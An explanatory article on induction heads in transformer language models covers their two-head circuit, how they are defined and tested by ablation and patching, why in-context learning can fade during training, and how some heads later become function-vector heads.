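# Induction heads as unstable components of language models, and what follows for interpretability and evaluation

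## Induction heads, circuits and checkpoints

An induction head is a small part of a transformer language model that continues patterns by copying. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text (a token is a word or part of one), the head makes B more probable as the next token when A appears again. A group at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021. The heads became a standard example in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because their function can be described in one sentence and anyone with access to a model's internals can test whether a given head performs it.

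Training adjusts a language model's weights over billions or trillions of tokens, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers have usually looked for components like induction heads at a single checkpoint, in a finished model. Work that follows heads across many checkpoints has shown that the heads that do induction early in training can differ from those that do it at the end, even in a model that completes patterns throughout.

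### How two heads complete a pattern

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Layers usually contain both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which carry information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) treats this movement of information as a head's basic function. Finally, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities.

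Where a head moves information from is a separate matter from what it moves. For the first, the head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more of the head's attention goes to that position:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j (q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. For the second, the head computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$ after multiplying it by an output matrix:

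$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

A model is given the sequence A B C D E A, with positions 1 to 6, and has to predict the next token. An early layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one just before it. At position 2, this head reads A from position 1 and adds the information "preceded by A" to that position's vector. At position 3 it adds "preceded by B", and so on.

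The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, its query encodes the current token, A. Its key at position 2 encodes the mark left by the previous-token head, "preceded by A". No other position carries a matching mark, so most of the attention goes to position 2, the token after the earlier A. The value there encodes that token's identity, B, which the head copies into position 6, raising the logit of B. A head that attends to the earlier A itself is a duplicate-token head. If the current token has not occurred before, the query has no match, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied then attend to the first token of the text and have no effect.

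One layer is not enough for this, because a head scores a position using only the vector there and the vector at the position it is attending from, and before any attention the vector for B contains no trace of the A in front of it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the mechanism nearly to its minimum by giving a simplified two-layer transformer a list of item-label pairs and asking for the label of one item. Under idealised assumptions, they proved that 19 numbers fully describe how the weights can change during training. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query item attend to the label that now carries information about a matching item, and one sends that label to the output. When they froze the other 16 at zero, the induction head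 emerged in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, meaning a small set of connected components that accounts for a behaviour under causal tests. Even small models rarely have only one such pair. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a similar matching task with images of handwritten characters. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer, and all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction. The connections were many-to-many, so no induction head was paired with only one previous-token head.

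### Two definitions under one name

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads by analyzing the weights of a small model. They described an induction head as one half of a two-layer mechanism, with keys shifted one token back and an output that copies. Applying this mechanistic definition requires tracing the weights in the same way, which nobody could do for a large model with MLPs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) defined induction heads by their behaviour. They fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and scored each head on two properties. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. Copying means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head could succeed by exploiting which words tend to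 go together.

Heads that pass the behavioural test can rely on different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies the previous A's *position*. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to the token there. This "pointer arithmetic" produces the same output as the standard mechanism but needs a duplicate-token head instead of a previous-token head.

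A head can also use the induction mechanism and still score low on these tests. The copying test measures a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that matches prefixes well will score low if later layers have to process its output first. Olsson and colleagues suspected this of a head in their 40-layer model that aligns words across English, French and German, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Both scores are also continuous, so a weak head with the standard induction circuit can fall below whatever cut-off a researcher picks.

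The translating head counts as an induction head because it copies random sequences, yet on multilingual text it translates. The behavioural test uses random tokens, which remove everything else a head could use, so a high score shows only what the head does when nothing but induction helps.

### The phase change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning (ICL), in which a model uses information in the prompt to do a task without any change to its weights. People use the term for two different measurements. The first is few-shot learning, which GPT-3 made familiar. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and researchers test whether the model handles the next case. The second involves no particular task and is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than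 tokens near the start.

Olsson and colleagues chose the second. Their ICL score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The score is negative when the model predicts the later token better, but they quote its size as a positive number. A size of 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

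"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers at successive points in training. In every model with more than one layer, the size of the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. The paper calls this the phase change. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

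Induction heads and in-context learning may emerge together because they share a cause, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps the model learns at this point how to chain heads across layers in general, and induction is just one of several mechanisms that become possible. To test for a causal link, they changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. The researchers also deleted heads one at a time and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

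Olsson and colleagues did not run deletions on large models. A full set requires removing each head in turn and running 10,000 examples each time, at every checkpoint, and the computation needed grows faster than the size of the model. In models with MLPs, in-context learning may also arise from interactions between MLPs and heads that a deletion cannot cleanly separate. Their evidence for large models was therefore weaker. They found the same curves as in small models, though at only 14 or 15 checkpoints rather than 200, and some striking examples of heads that translate or match abstract patterns. They also argued that a mechanism known from small models would plausibly extend to such cases. They rated their evidence that induction heads supply *most* in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational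 for large models.

The score barely changes once the phase change is over. It stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, though the larger model would be expected to do better at few-shot translation. The larger model gains its advantage within the first few tokens of a text, so a comparison of positions 50 and 500 does not capture it. Olsson and colleagues rightly concluded that "a lot could be changing during training" while the score stays constant, and they considered their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training. They also stopped training their small models after about 10 billion tokens, so they did not test what happens to induction heads in a much longer run. Singh and colleagues note that few-shot ability fades again in some small transformers if training continues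 long enough.

### Testing a circuit and comparing two of them

The simplest causal test is ablation, in which a researcher removes a head's contribution and observes what the model loses. The crudest method sets the head's output to zero, which can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Less disruptive methods replace the output with the head's average output or its output on other text.

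Removing one head at a time can badly mislead researchers about which heads matter. In the model that Singh and colleagues trained, accuracy was 99.99 per cent with every head in place. It was about 98 per cent when the strongest induction head was the only second-layer head left on, and also about 98 per cent when that head alone was switched off. A researcher who only deleted single heads would have concluded that almost none of them mattered. Ablating a suspected group together avoids some of this problem, provided there is a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares each group with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

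Patching is more delicate. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not, then copies an internal state from one run into the other and checks whether the behaviour appears or disappears. Path patching limits the swap to one connection. *Interpretability in the Wild (2022)* introduced it to trace how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. For induction, the second prompt might be F B C D E A, in which the final A has no earlier A to match. We run the original prompt again, but compute the induction head's key at position 2 from what the previous-token head wrote when it read F, leaving everything else unchanged. If attention to B collapses, that connection carried the information the induction head used to match the two As.

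In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used this method to test the textbook account of induction. Their model had two layers of eight heads, with one previous-token head and two induction heads. They kept only the paths into the induction heads that are part of the textbook account, fed the other paths from unrelated text, and measured how much the loss changed on each token of ordinary web text. On their scale, 0 per cent means an account does no better than assuming the induction heads have no effect, and 100 per cent means it reproduces the original loss on every token. The textbook account scored 28.2 per cent. The score rose to 48.6 per cent when they let the induction heads read a token's identity through the other first-layer heads as well as directly, and to 55.2 per cent when they also allowed matches on up to three tokens.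 It reached 73.5 per cent when they also accounted for what they call parroting, in which one of the two induction heads favoured tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them.

The low score means that the two-head account, the cleanest known circuit in the field, only partly described its heads, even in a two-layer network. It does not make the account false, and it comes from a severe measure applied to one small model. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* sets a correspondingly high standard for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and all these results hold on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

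Causal tests are expensive, so surveys of many heads usually begin with selectivity, which compares a head's attention to the position its supposed job requires with its attention elsewhere. Xu's formula divides the attention on the target by an even share:

$$\mathrm{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of target positions. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. With 256 tokens and one target, the head must put roughly a fifth of its attention on the target. The printed formula cannot exceed 255 in this setting, yet Xu reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. Xu presumably divided by the head's measured attention to other positions, which would lower the requirement to about a sixth. Selectivity measures only where a head attends,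 so ablation is needed to determine how the rest of the model uses its output.

Jaccard overlap compares the lists of induction heads from two checkpoints by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose an early checkpoint has induction heads {p, q, r, s} and the final one has {r, s, t, u}. Two of the six heads are on both lists, so the overlap is one third, although half of the early heads survived. The overlap would also be one third if the early list were {p, q} and the final one {p, q, r, s, t, u}, where no heads dropped out and four joined. The overlap should therefore be reported with the lists. A head also counts as having dropped out if its selectivity drifts just below the cutoff, for example from 51 to 49. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found overlaps of about a third between early and final induction circuits in three models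 of the billion-parameter class.

### What can persist, and what can become of a head

"The model still does induction" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the behaviour persists, so that the model still predicts B when given A B … A. Prompts alone are enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that the algorithm persists, so that the model still reaches B by marking each token with its predecessor and matching on the mark. A model that used pointer arithmetic instead would give the same answers, so establishing this claim requires something like path patching. The most specific claim is that particular heads persist, so that the fourth head of the sixth layer, for example, still plays the same role as before. Establishing this requires measuring the same heads again.

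Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starts, on children's stories with a small retrieval task planted among them. All six runs learned the task, but each used different heads for it. This shows that different heads can produce the same behaviour, although it compares separate runs rather than successive points in one run. A stable head also doesn't guarantee a stable algorithm, since an induction head could in principle switch from relying on a previous-token head to relying on a duplicate-token head.

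When a head stops being a plain induction head, one or more of four things may have happened.

- It may have been **replaced**: other heads now do its work, and the model keeps the function.
- It may have moved to another job, such as attending to duplicates, which may or may not still feed into induction.
- It may be shared between two strategies. A model can often answer either by copying from the prompt or by in-weights learning, that is, from associations stored during training, and one head could serve both.
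- It may have retired, so that ablating it no longer costs the model anything on the task. Many such heads would look like attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text says. Since a working induction head also rests there when it finds no match, only a text with repeats in it can tell the two apart.

Suppose an examiner uses ablation and path patching to establish that three heads carry out induction at one checkpoint, and sets up a monitor that reads those heads. After further training, the model completes repeated patterns as well as it did before, so its outputs give no reason to look again. The same three heads may still carry out induction, other heads may now carry out the same algorithm, or the model may produce the same behaviour with a different algorithm. In the last case, the monitor could be reading three attention sinks. How much of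 what someone learns at one checkpoint holds at the next, and what would they have to measure again to find out?

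## Small transformers that gain and then lose in-context learning

Small transformers trained on data that allows two different strategies are the clearest example of models that keep their behaviour but change their algorithm. Researchers can test at each checkpoint which strategy produces the output.

### An ability that fades while the loss falls

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their standard dataset had 1,600 characters, each with a fixed numerical label and 20 different images. A training sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, whose label the model had to predict. Three of the pairs showed the same character as the query, and another three showed a second character, so the model could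 not succeed by repeating the most common label.

The model can use ICL by finding a context image that resembles the query and copying the label beside it, much as an induction head would. Because the labels never change, it can also ignore the context and rely on in-weights learning (IWL). Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so we can't tell from training accuracy which one the model is using.

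Singh and colleagues tested in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) separately. The ICL test shows two characters four times each and randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1, so memorised labels are useless and guessing scores 50 per cent. The IWL test keeps the usual labels but leaves the query's character out of the context, so the model can't copy its label from there.

In-context learning (ICL) accuracy rose, peaked and then gradually disappeared, while in-weights learning accuracy rose slowly and training loss kept falling. Stephanie Chan and colleagues saw no decline when they trained models with the same settings in 2022, but they stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL accuracy had peaked. The new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Even the longest run covered fewer than two billion of about $10^{27}$ possible sequences, so the models cannot have lost the ability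 by memorising whole sequences, although the same 32,000 images recurred often.

Deeper models lost in-context learning (ICL) at a similar rate to shallower ones, and an 18-layer model reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one. The data mattered more. With more characters, ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly. Going from 10 to 20 images per character also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. When Singh and colleagues held the total at 256,000 images, ICL was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters of 20 images each than with 1,600 characters of 160 images each, perhaps because each character comes up less often when there are more of them.

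All characters were equally common in these runs. Words in a language instead follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. When the training data had a Zipf exponent of 1, meaning a character's frequency was proportional to one divided by its rank, ICL peaked much later and declined more slowly. With an exponent of 2, a handful of characters dominated the data and ICL never appeared.

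The most reliable remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding the sum of their squares to the loss. At moderate strengths, ICL held steady until the runs ended, while IWL rose and fell instead. Singh and colleagues infer that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights. At strengths above 0.0001, ICL became transient again. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalised only the MLPs or the image encoder. Earlier research had located memorised associations in MLPs, so the penalty probably protected ICL by making memorisation harder.

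This suggested that the two strategies compete for room in the network. Wider models gave some support to this, since in-context learning (ICL) peaked higher and faded more slowly in them. When the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one of the strategies, extra width consistently improved in-weights learning (IWL) but not ICL. Width therefore seems to help ICL by making space for both strategies. The evidence was indirect, since nobody had yet traced either circuit.

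The same work also found that the models did better on the IWL test when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong image. This suggests that ICL was not being replaced by pure memorisation, which would not depend on the label being there.

### Four tests for three strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a model small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They rotated and flipped the Omniglot characters to get 12,800 classes, still with 20 images each, and shortened the context to two image-label pairs, one of which always showed the query's character.

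Suppose that during training character X always has the label 24, Y has 25, V has 31 and W has 57. Given the training sequence "X 24, Y 25, X", for example, the model should answer 24. The table shows how each test alters this sequence and what a model would answer under three strategies. The third is a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the model picks the label in the prompt that its weights associate with the query.

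| Test | Sequence | ICL | CIWL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Training) | X 24, Y 25, X | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | guesses 0 or 1 | 24, which the scoring ignores |
| IWL | V 31, W 57, X | guesses 31 or 57 | guesses 31 or 57 | 24 |
| CIWL | V 24, W 57, X | guesses 24 or 57 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24, X | 25 | 24 | 24 |

All the tests except IWL are scored on only the two labels in the prompt, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the Flip test, the two labels are swapped, so the strategies give opposite answers. The label next to X counts as correct, so a model relying purely on ICL scores 100 per cent and one relying purely on CIWL scores zero. The ICL and CIWL tests show whether each strategy is available, and the Flip test shows which one determines the output when they conflict.

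ICL and CIWL were both present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Over that period, the Flip score fell from its peak through 50 per cent towards zero, while accuracy on the CIWL test rose to 98.7 per cent. Pure IWL barely developed. After a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test was 0.08 per cent, against a chance level of about 0.008 per cent. The strategy that replaced ICL still depends on the context, but not on which label is next to which image. This revises the 2023 account, which described the replacement as IWL.

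### The second layer stays and the first layer changes

At the end of training, the heads in layer 2 attend from the query to the label that the query's character had during training, regardless of which image is now next to it, and copy that label to the output. To confirm the copying, Singh and colleagues forced individual heads to split their attention between the two labels in set proportions, and the output followed those proportions almost perfectly.

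A one-layer model trained on the same data learned CIWL but never showed ICL. Yet the two-layer model depended heavily on its first layer. Removing layer 1's direct effect on the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent. But layer 1 also contributes to the queries, keys and values that the layer-2 heads compute. Removing these contributions separately lowered accuracy to 95.4 per cent for queries, 59.3 per cent for values and 57.5 per cent for keys. Keys and values come from the positions that a head attends to, so layer 2 needs layer 1 to write something at the label positions, just as an induction head needs a previous-token head to mark each token with its predecessor.

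They next tested whether the two strategies share this machinery by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. They attached layer 2 and the output weights from the end of training to the first half of the network from each earlier checkpoint. The combined networks showed the same rise and fall of ICL as the original run, except in the initial flat stretch before the circuits had formed. The final layer 2 could therefore still support ICL when paired with an earlier layer 1, even though the final model no longer did ICL.

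In the complementary experiment, the researchers froze the first half of the network at a given checkpoint and took the second half from later ones. The model kept behaving as it had at the frozen checkpoint. Together, the two swaps show that the change from ICL to CIWL happens in the first half of the network.

While in-context learning dominated, some layer-1 heads attended from each label to the image just before it, but later these heads attended from each label to itself.

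In the Flip sequence X 25, Y 24, X, layer 1 early in training marks the label 25 with information about the image of X next to it. Layer 2 matches the query X with that mark and copies 25. Later, the layer-1 heads attend from each label to itself, so the mark can no longer contain information about the neighbouring image. Singh and colleagues believe that the heads now add something like a typical image of the character that had that label in training. Since 24 was X's label in training, it would then carry a mark resembling X, and layer 2 would match it and copy 24. They could not verify this directly, and their evidence is that layer 2 hardly changes.

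On this account, the "induction heads" in layer 2 do much the same thing throughout training, finding the label whose mark resembles the query and copying it. Whether this counts as ICL depends on where the mark comes from. Someone who identified these heads when ICL was at its peak would find them still copying labels at the end of training, even though the algorithm had changed. On ordinary training sequences, the heads would even attend to the same label as before, because both strategies give the same answer. The Flip test reveals the change because it makes the strategies give different answers.

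The previous-token heads are less permanent. In the main run, three of the eight layer-1 heads were the main previous-token heads, and removing them at the peak reduced ICL accuracy to chance. The researchers then retrained the model from the same initial weights with those three heads switched off from the start. ICL still emerged, with a slight delay, so other heads must have performed the same function. Knowing which heads supported ICL in the first run was therefore not enough to prevent it in the second.

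### Why in-context learning appears at all

It is odd that the model acquires ICL first if CIWL eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues showed that ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL. Throughout training, they prevented layer-1 heads from attending to the previous token. ICL never appeared, and CIWL developed much as it did without this restriction.

They found that CIWL helps the model learn ICL, rather than the reverse. When they trained a model on data that only ICL could solve, by reassigning the labels in every sequence, it hit a plateau and learned very slowly. The ordinary data, which also allows CIWL, had produced ICL quickly. They then repeated the ICL-only training with layer 2 and the output weights fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run. This time the model learned ICL quickly, because the second half of the circuit was already in place and it only had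 to learn the first half.

That second half came from a run in which ICL had been active, so ICL might have shaped it. To rule this out, they trained another model on data that only CIWL could solve and took its layer 2 from various points in training. Layers from between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed a new model to learn ICL, but earlier and later ones did not. For a while, learning CIWL produces a layer 2 that ICL can use, but further training makes the layer too specialised for this.

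ICL also has to form before CIWL is complete. When the researchers switched the CIWL-only model to training on ordinary data, ICL appeared briefly if they switched early but never if they switched late. This may explain why ICL fails to emerge on data with few characters and few images of each, where CIWL may form too quickly.

Singh and colleagues call the relationship "coopetition", a term for rivals who also cooperate. The strategies cooperate in the sense that they share layer 2, so progress on one is progress on the other. They compete over layer 1, where a head that attends mostly to the previous token cannot also attend mostly to its own position. The researchers condensed the idea into a loss function for four vectors, which they trained by gradient descent:

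$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = {} & \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu_1\right) \times \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 \\
& + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The vector $a$ stands for the layer-1 component that ICL needs, $d$ for the layer-1 component that CIWL needs, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared components in layer 2. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a three-way product matches its target only when all three components match theirs. The bracket contains the ICL error plus a constant $\mu_1$, and the factor after it is the CIWL error.

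Because the two factors multiply, the first line is zero when the CIWL error is zero, but an ICL error of zero still leaves $\mu_1$ times the CIWL error. A positive $\mu_1$ therefore makes CIWL the better solution in the long run. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, is a penalty that vanishes only when $a$ or $d$ is zero. The loss reaches zero when $b$, $c$ and $d$ match their targets and $a$ is zero.

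In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, which made $d$ slower to learn. Both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ were 0.1. The ICL error fell first, as $a$, $b$ and $c$ approached their targets. Then $d$ approached its target, using $b$ and $c$, and the last term pushed $a$ back to zero, so the ICL error rose again. With $\mu_1$ at zero, ICL was learned first and persisted.

The researchers chose the constant and the vector sizes by hand to make CIWL slower but eventually better, so the toy model does not explain why it is. The model does show that these assumptions, together with shared parts and a penalty for keeping both strategies, are enough to make ICL rise and then fall. The error of CIWL also rose briefly just as ICL was forming, an effect nobody had deliberately built in. When the researchers looked again at the loss curves of the real transformer, they found a similar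 temporary rise.

If the model is right, ICL should also last on data where it does the task as well as CIWL. In the original data, ICL has to match the query with a different image of the same character, while CIWL matches the query with a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues changed the data so that the image in the context was identical to the query. Each character still had 20 images, so CIWL was as hard as before. ICL now persisted, and the Flip score approached 100 per cent. They repeated the change in the 12-layer set-up from 2023. ICL fades so slowly there that the unmodified run did not lose it completely, but with identical images the Flip score showed no sign of falling.

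Two-layer models with MLPs behaved similarly on the main dataset, but with only 5 images per character, ICL faded and then came back. Singh and colleagues therefore avoided claims about where such models eventually settle. Fading also doesn't always involve induction heads. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, and explains it as a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity, an idea related to free-energy accounts of training. Park et al. (2025), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that changing the context length or the amount of training can change which of several algorithms dominates. They doubt that any general claim about ICL holds in all settings. The shared second layer is therefore a well-tested explanation of why one small model loses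 ICL, but other models may lose it for other reasons.

### Evidence from models trained on natural text

The 2023 experiments did not include a large language model, and the later studies described here have not found the full pattern in a model trained on natural text. In that pattern, ICL on ordinary words emerges, then fades permanently and is replaced by CIWL, while the heads that do the copying remain. The later studies have found several related changes, some in the opposite direction.

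ICL may fade less in language models. Natural language has a large vocabulary and a Zipfian distribution, and both properties delayed the decline in the Omniglot models. Singh and colleagues suggested that this delay might explain why nobody had documented fading in large models. In their experiment closest to language, they replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMa models, grouped into 3,200 clusters of five similar tokens. ICL faded in all eight of these datasets, and sooner than with images. But the task was still to match items with labels, and the items in a cluster were similar rather than identical. When a word recurs in a text, it is usually the same token each time, which resembles the condition under which ICL persisted in the 2025 work.

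Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits this in *Dual Process Learning*. They trained a four-layer transformer on an item-label task in which the matching item in the context was the same token as the query, and ICL on familiar tokens persisted. However, their labels were slightly inconsistent, so memorising them could not give perfect accuracy, and this may also have helped ICL persist.

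The same work is the main source for the claim that in-context learning (ICL) fades in real language models. Anand and colleagues distinguish ordinary ICL from structural ICL, which has to work even when one or more tokens have random vectors that the model has never encountered. Similarly, a person can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word.

They looked for it in the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models with public checkpoints. BERT fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one. At each checkpoint they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise nouns and adjectives from the model's internal vectors. They then tested the probe on sentences such as "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. Its accuracy on these sentences rose early in BERT's training and then dropped to chance.

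They found the same rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B, a model that does predict the next token. The prompt was the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with letters of the alphabet as the terms. Accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect with ordinary letters, but when X was an untrained token, it rose and then fell below chance. Pythia had become better at using the prompt for familiar vectors while losing the ability to handle unfamiliar ones. An analysis of one of their small models suggests that this happens because training moves the vectors of known words away from the region where random vectors lie, so an untrained token becomes an input unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

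The MultiBERTs also come closest to showing a decline in ordinary ICL. A probe recognised parts of speech better from the vectors after layer 7 than from the context-free input vectors, but most of this advantage disappeared over training, and it disappeared faster for common words. In sentences with swapped words, such as "The happy is dog", the probe's answers shifted from following a word's position to following its identity. This resembles the shift from context to memory in the Omniglot models. But "happy" is nearly always an adjective, and such a sentence has no clearly correct reading, so the result shows a change in which source of information dominates, not that the model lost the ability to use context when it needed to.

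To prevent the loss of structural ICL, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, in which they reset all the model's word vectors at regular intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. Structural ICL then persisted, but the model could no longer memorise anything about individual words. When they stopped the resets after an initial period, the model used memorised answers for common tokens and structural ICL for rare and new ones. The L2 penalty that had preserved ordinary ICL in 2023 did not preserve structural ICL, which is further evidence that the two can fade for different reasons. The researchers also trained GPT-2 large for 2,000 more steps with random vectors in place of about 10 per cent of the tokens. Its accuracy on syllogisms rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent with unseen tokens and fell from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent with ordinary ones.

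Simple copying looks stable in more recent models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked it in OLMo-2, an open model family with public checkpoints. Both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter versions could copy a repeated label at every checkpoint tested, from a few tens of billions of training tokens to about 4 trillion. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads eliminated the advantage of the repeated label from the first checkpoint onwards. Because the tests covered only six checkpoints for one model and five for the other, they could have missed a temporary loss of copying, though not a permanent one.

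Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, even found that one use of context grows during training. Their prompts define endings for invented words, such as one ending for "big" and others for "one" and "many", and show three of the four possible combinations. The model has to produce the fourth. It can apply the definitions, or it can copy the ending from the most similar example, which gives the wrong answer. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, blocking attention to the similar example changed the output most. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, blocking attention to the requested value began to matter more. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Of 16 other series of checkpoints, four ended above the researchers' threshold for accuracy, one got part of the way and 11 stayed below it.

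These results do not rule out the kind of fading seen with Omniglot, because the endings change with every prompt and the model has no memorised answer to use instead. In the small transformers, ICL faded only where the model could also solve the task by memorising. A proper test in a language model has to use prompts that conflict with something the model has learned, as the Flip test does.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, on eight datasets of texts labelled by sentiment or topic. They swapped the labels in the prompt, so that enthusiastic film reviews were labelled negative. A model that follows the prompt should label the next enthusiastic review negative, while one that relies on memorised associations should label it positive. The developers had trained these models on 9 to 90 times as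 much data as the widely used Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for their size. Singh and colleagues had feared that in-context learning might disappear under such overtraining.

Wen and colleagues found that the models switched repeatedly, and often abruptly, between following the prompt and following memory, with no steady decline. The larger models followed the prompt more often. In a related test, the answers to the sums in the prompt run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next sum rather than continue the series. On this test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

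Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the swings, since accuracy on ordinary versions of such tasks was stable. One more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which wins. In a small experiment on the test with the sums, they could steady the model in either direction by selecting the data for further training. The proposed competition is similar to the one in the two-layer transformer, except that the advantage shifts back and forth. A single switch for the whole model would not explain the results well, because scores on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints.

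All of this evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the same heads remain in place during a swing. The checkpoints are public, so the layer swaps from the two-layer model could be tried on them. Joining the lower layers of the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens to the upper layers of the one at 2.19 trillion, and then the reverse, would be a first step towards locating the change within the network.

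## Induction heads that turn into function-vector heads

In the small transformers trained on Omniglot, the heads that copied labels kept doing so while the layer below them changed the algorithm, but in language models trained on ordinary text, some heads seem to change function. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that many heads have high induction scores early in training but later lose them and become function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They also found that function-vector heads matter far more than induction heads for few-shot learning in most fully trained models.

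### How to extract a function vector

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and Roee Hendel and colleagues described a similar vector at about the same time. Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", and ends with a new word. A head's output on this prompt could depend on the task, the particular words, or both. Averaging the output over many such prompts removes most of what is specific to the words and keeps what the prompts share. If inserting this average into a prompt that does not demonstrate the task makes the model produce opposites, the head's output must encode the task.

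Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in this way. For each task $t$, they computed the head's average output $\bar{a}^t$ over prompts with ten examples each. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might appear next to "short" and the prompt no longer showed how to get from a word to its answer. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the average and measured how much this helped:

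$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

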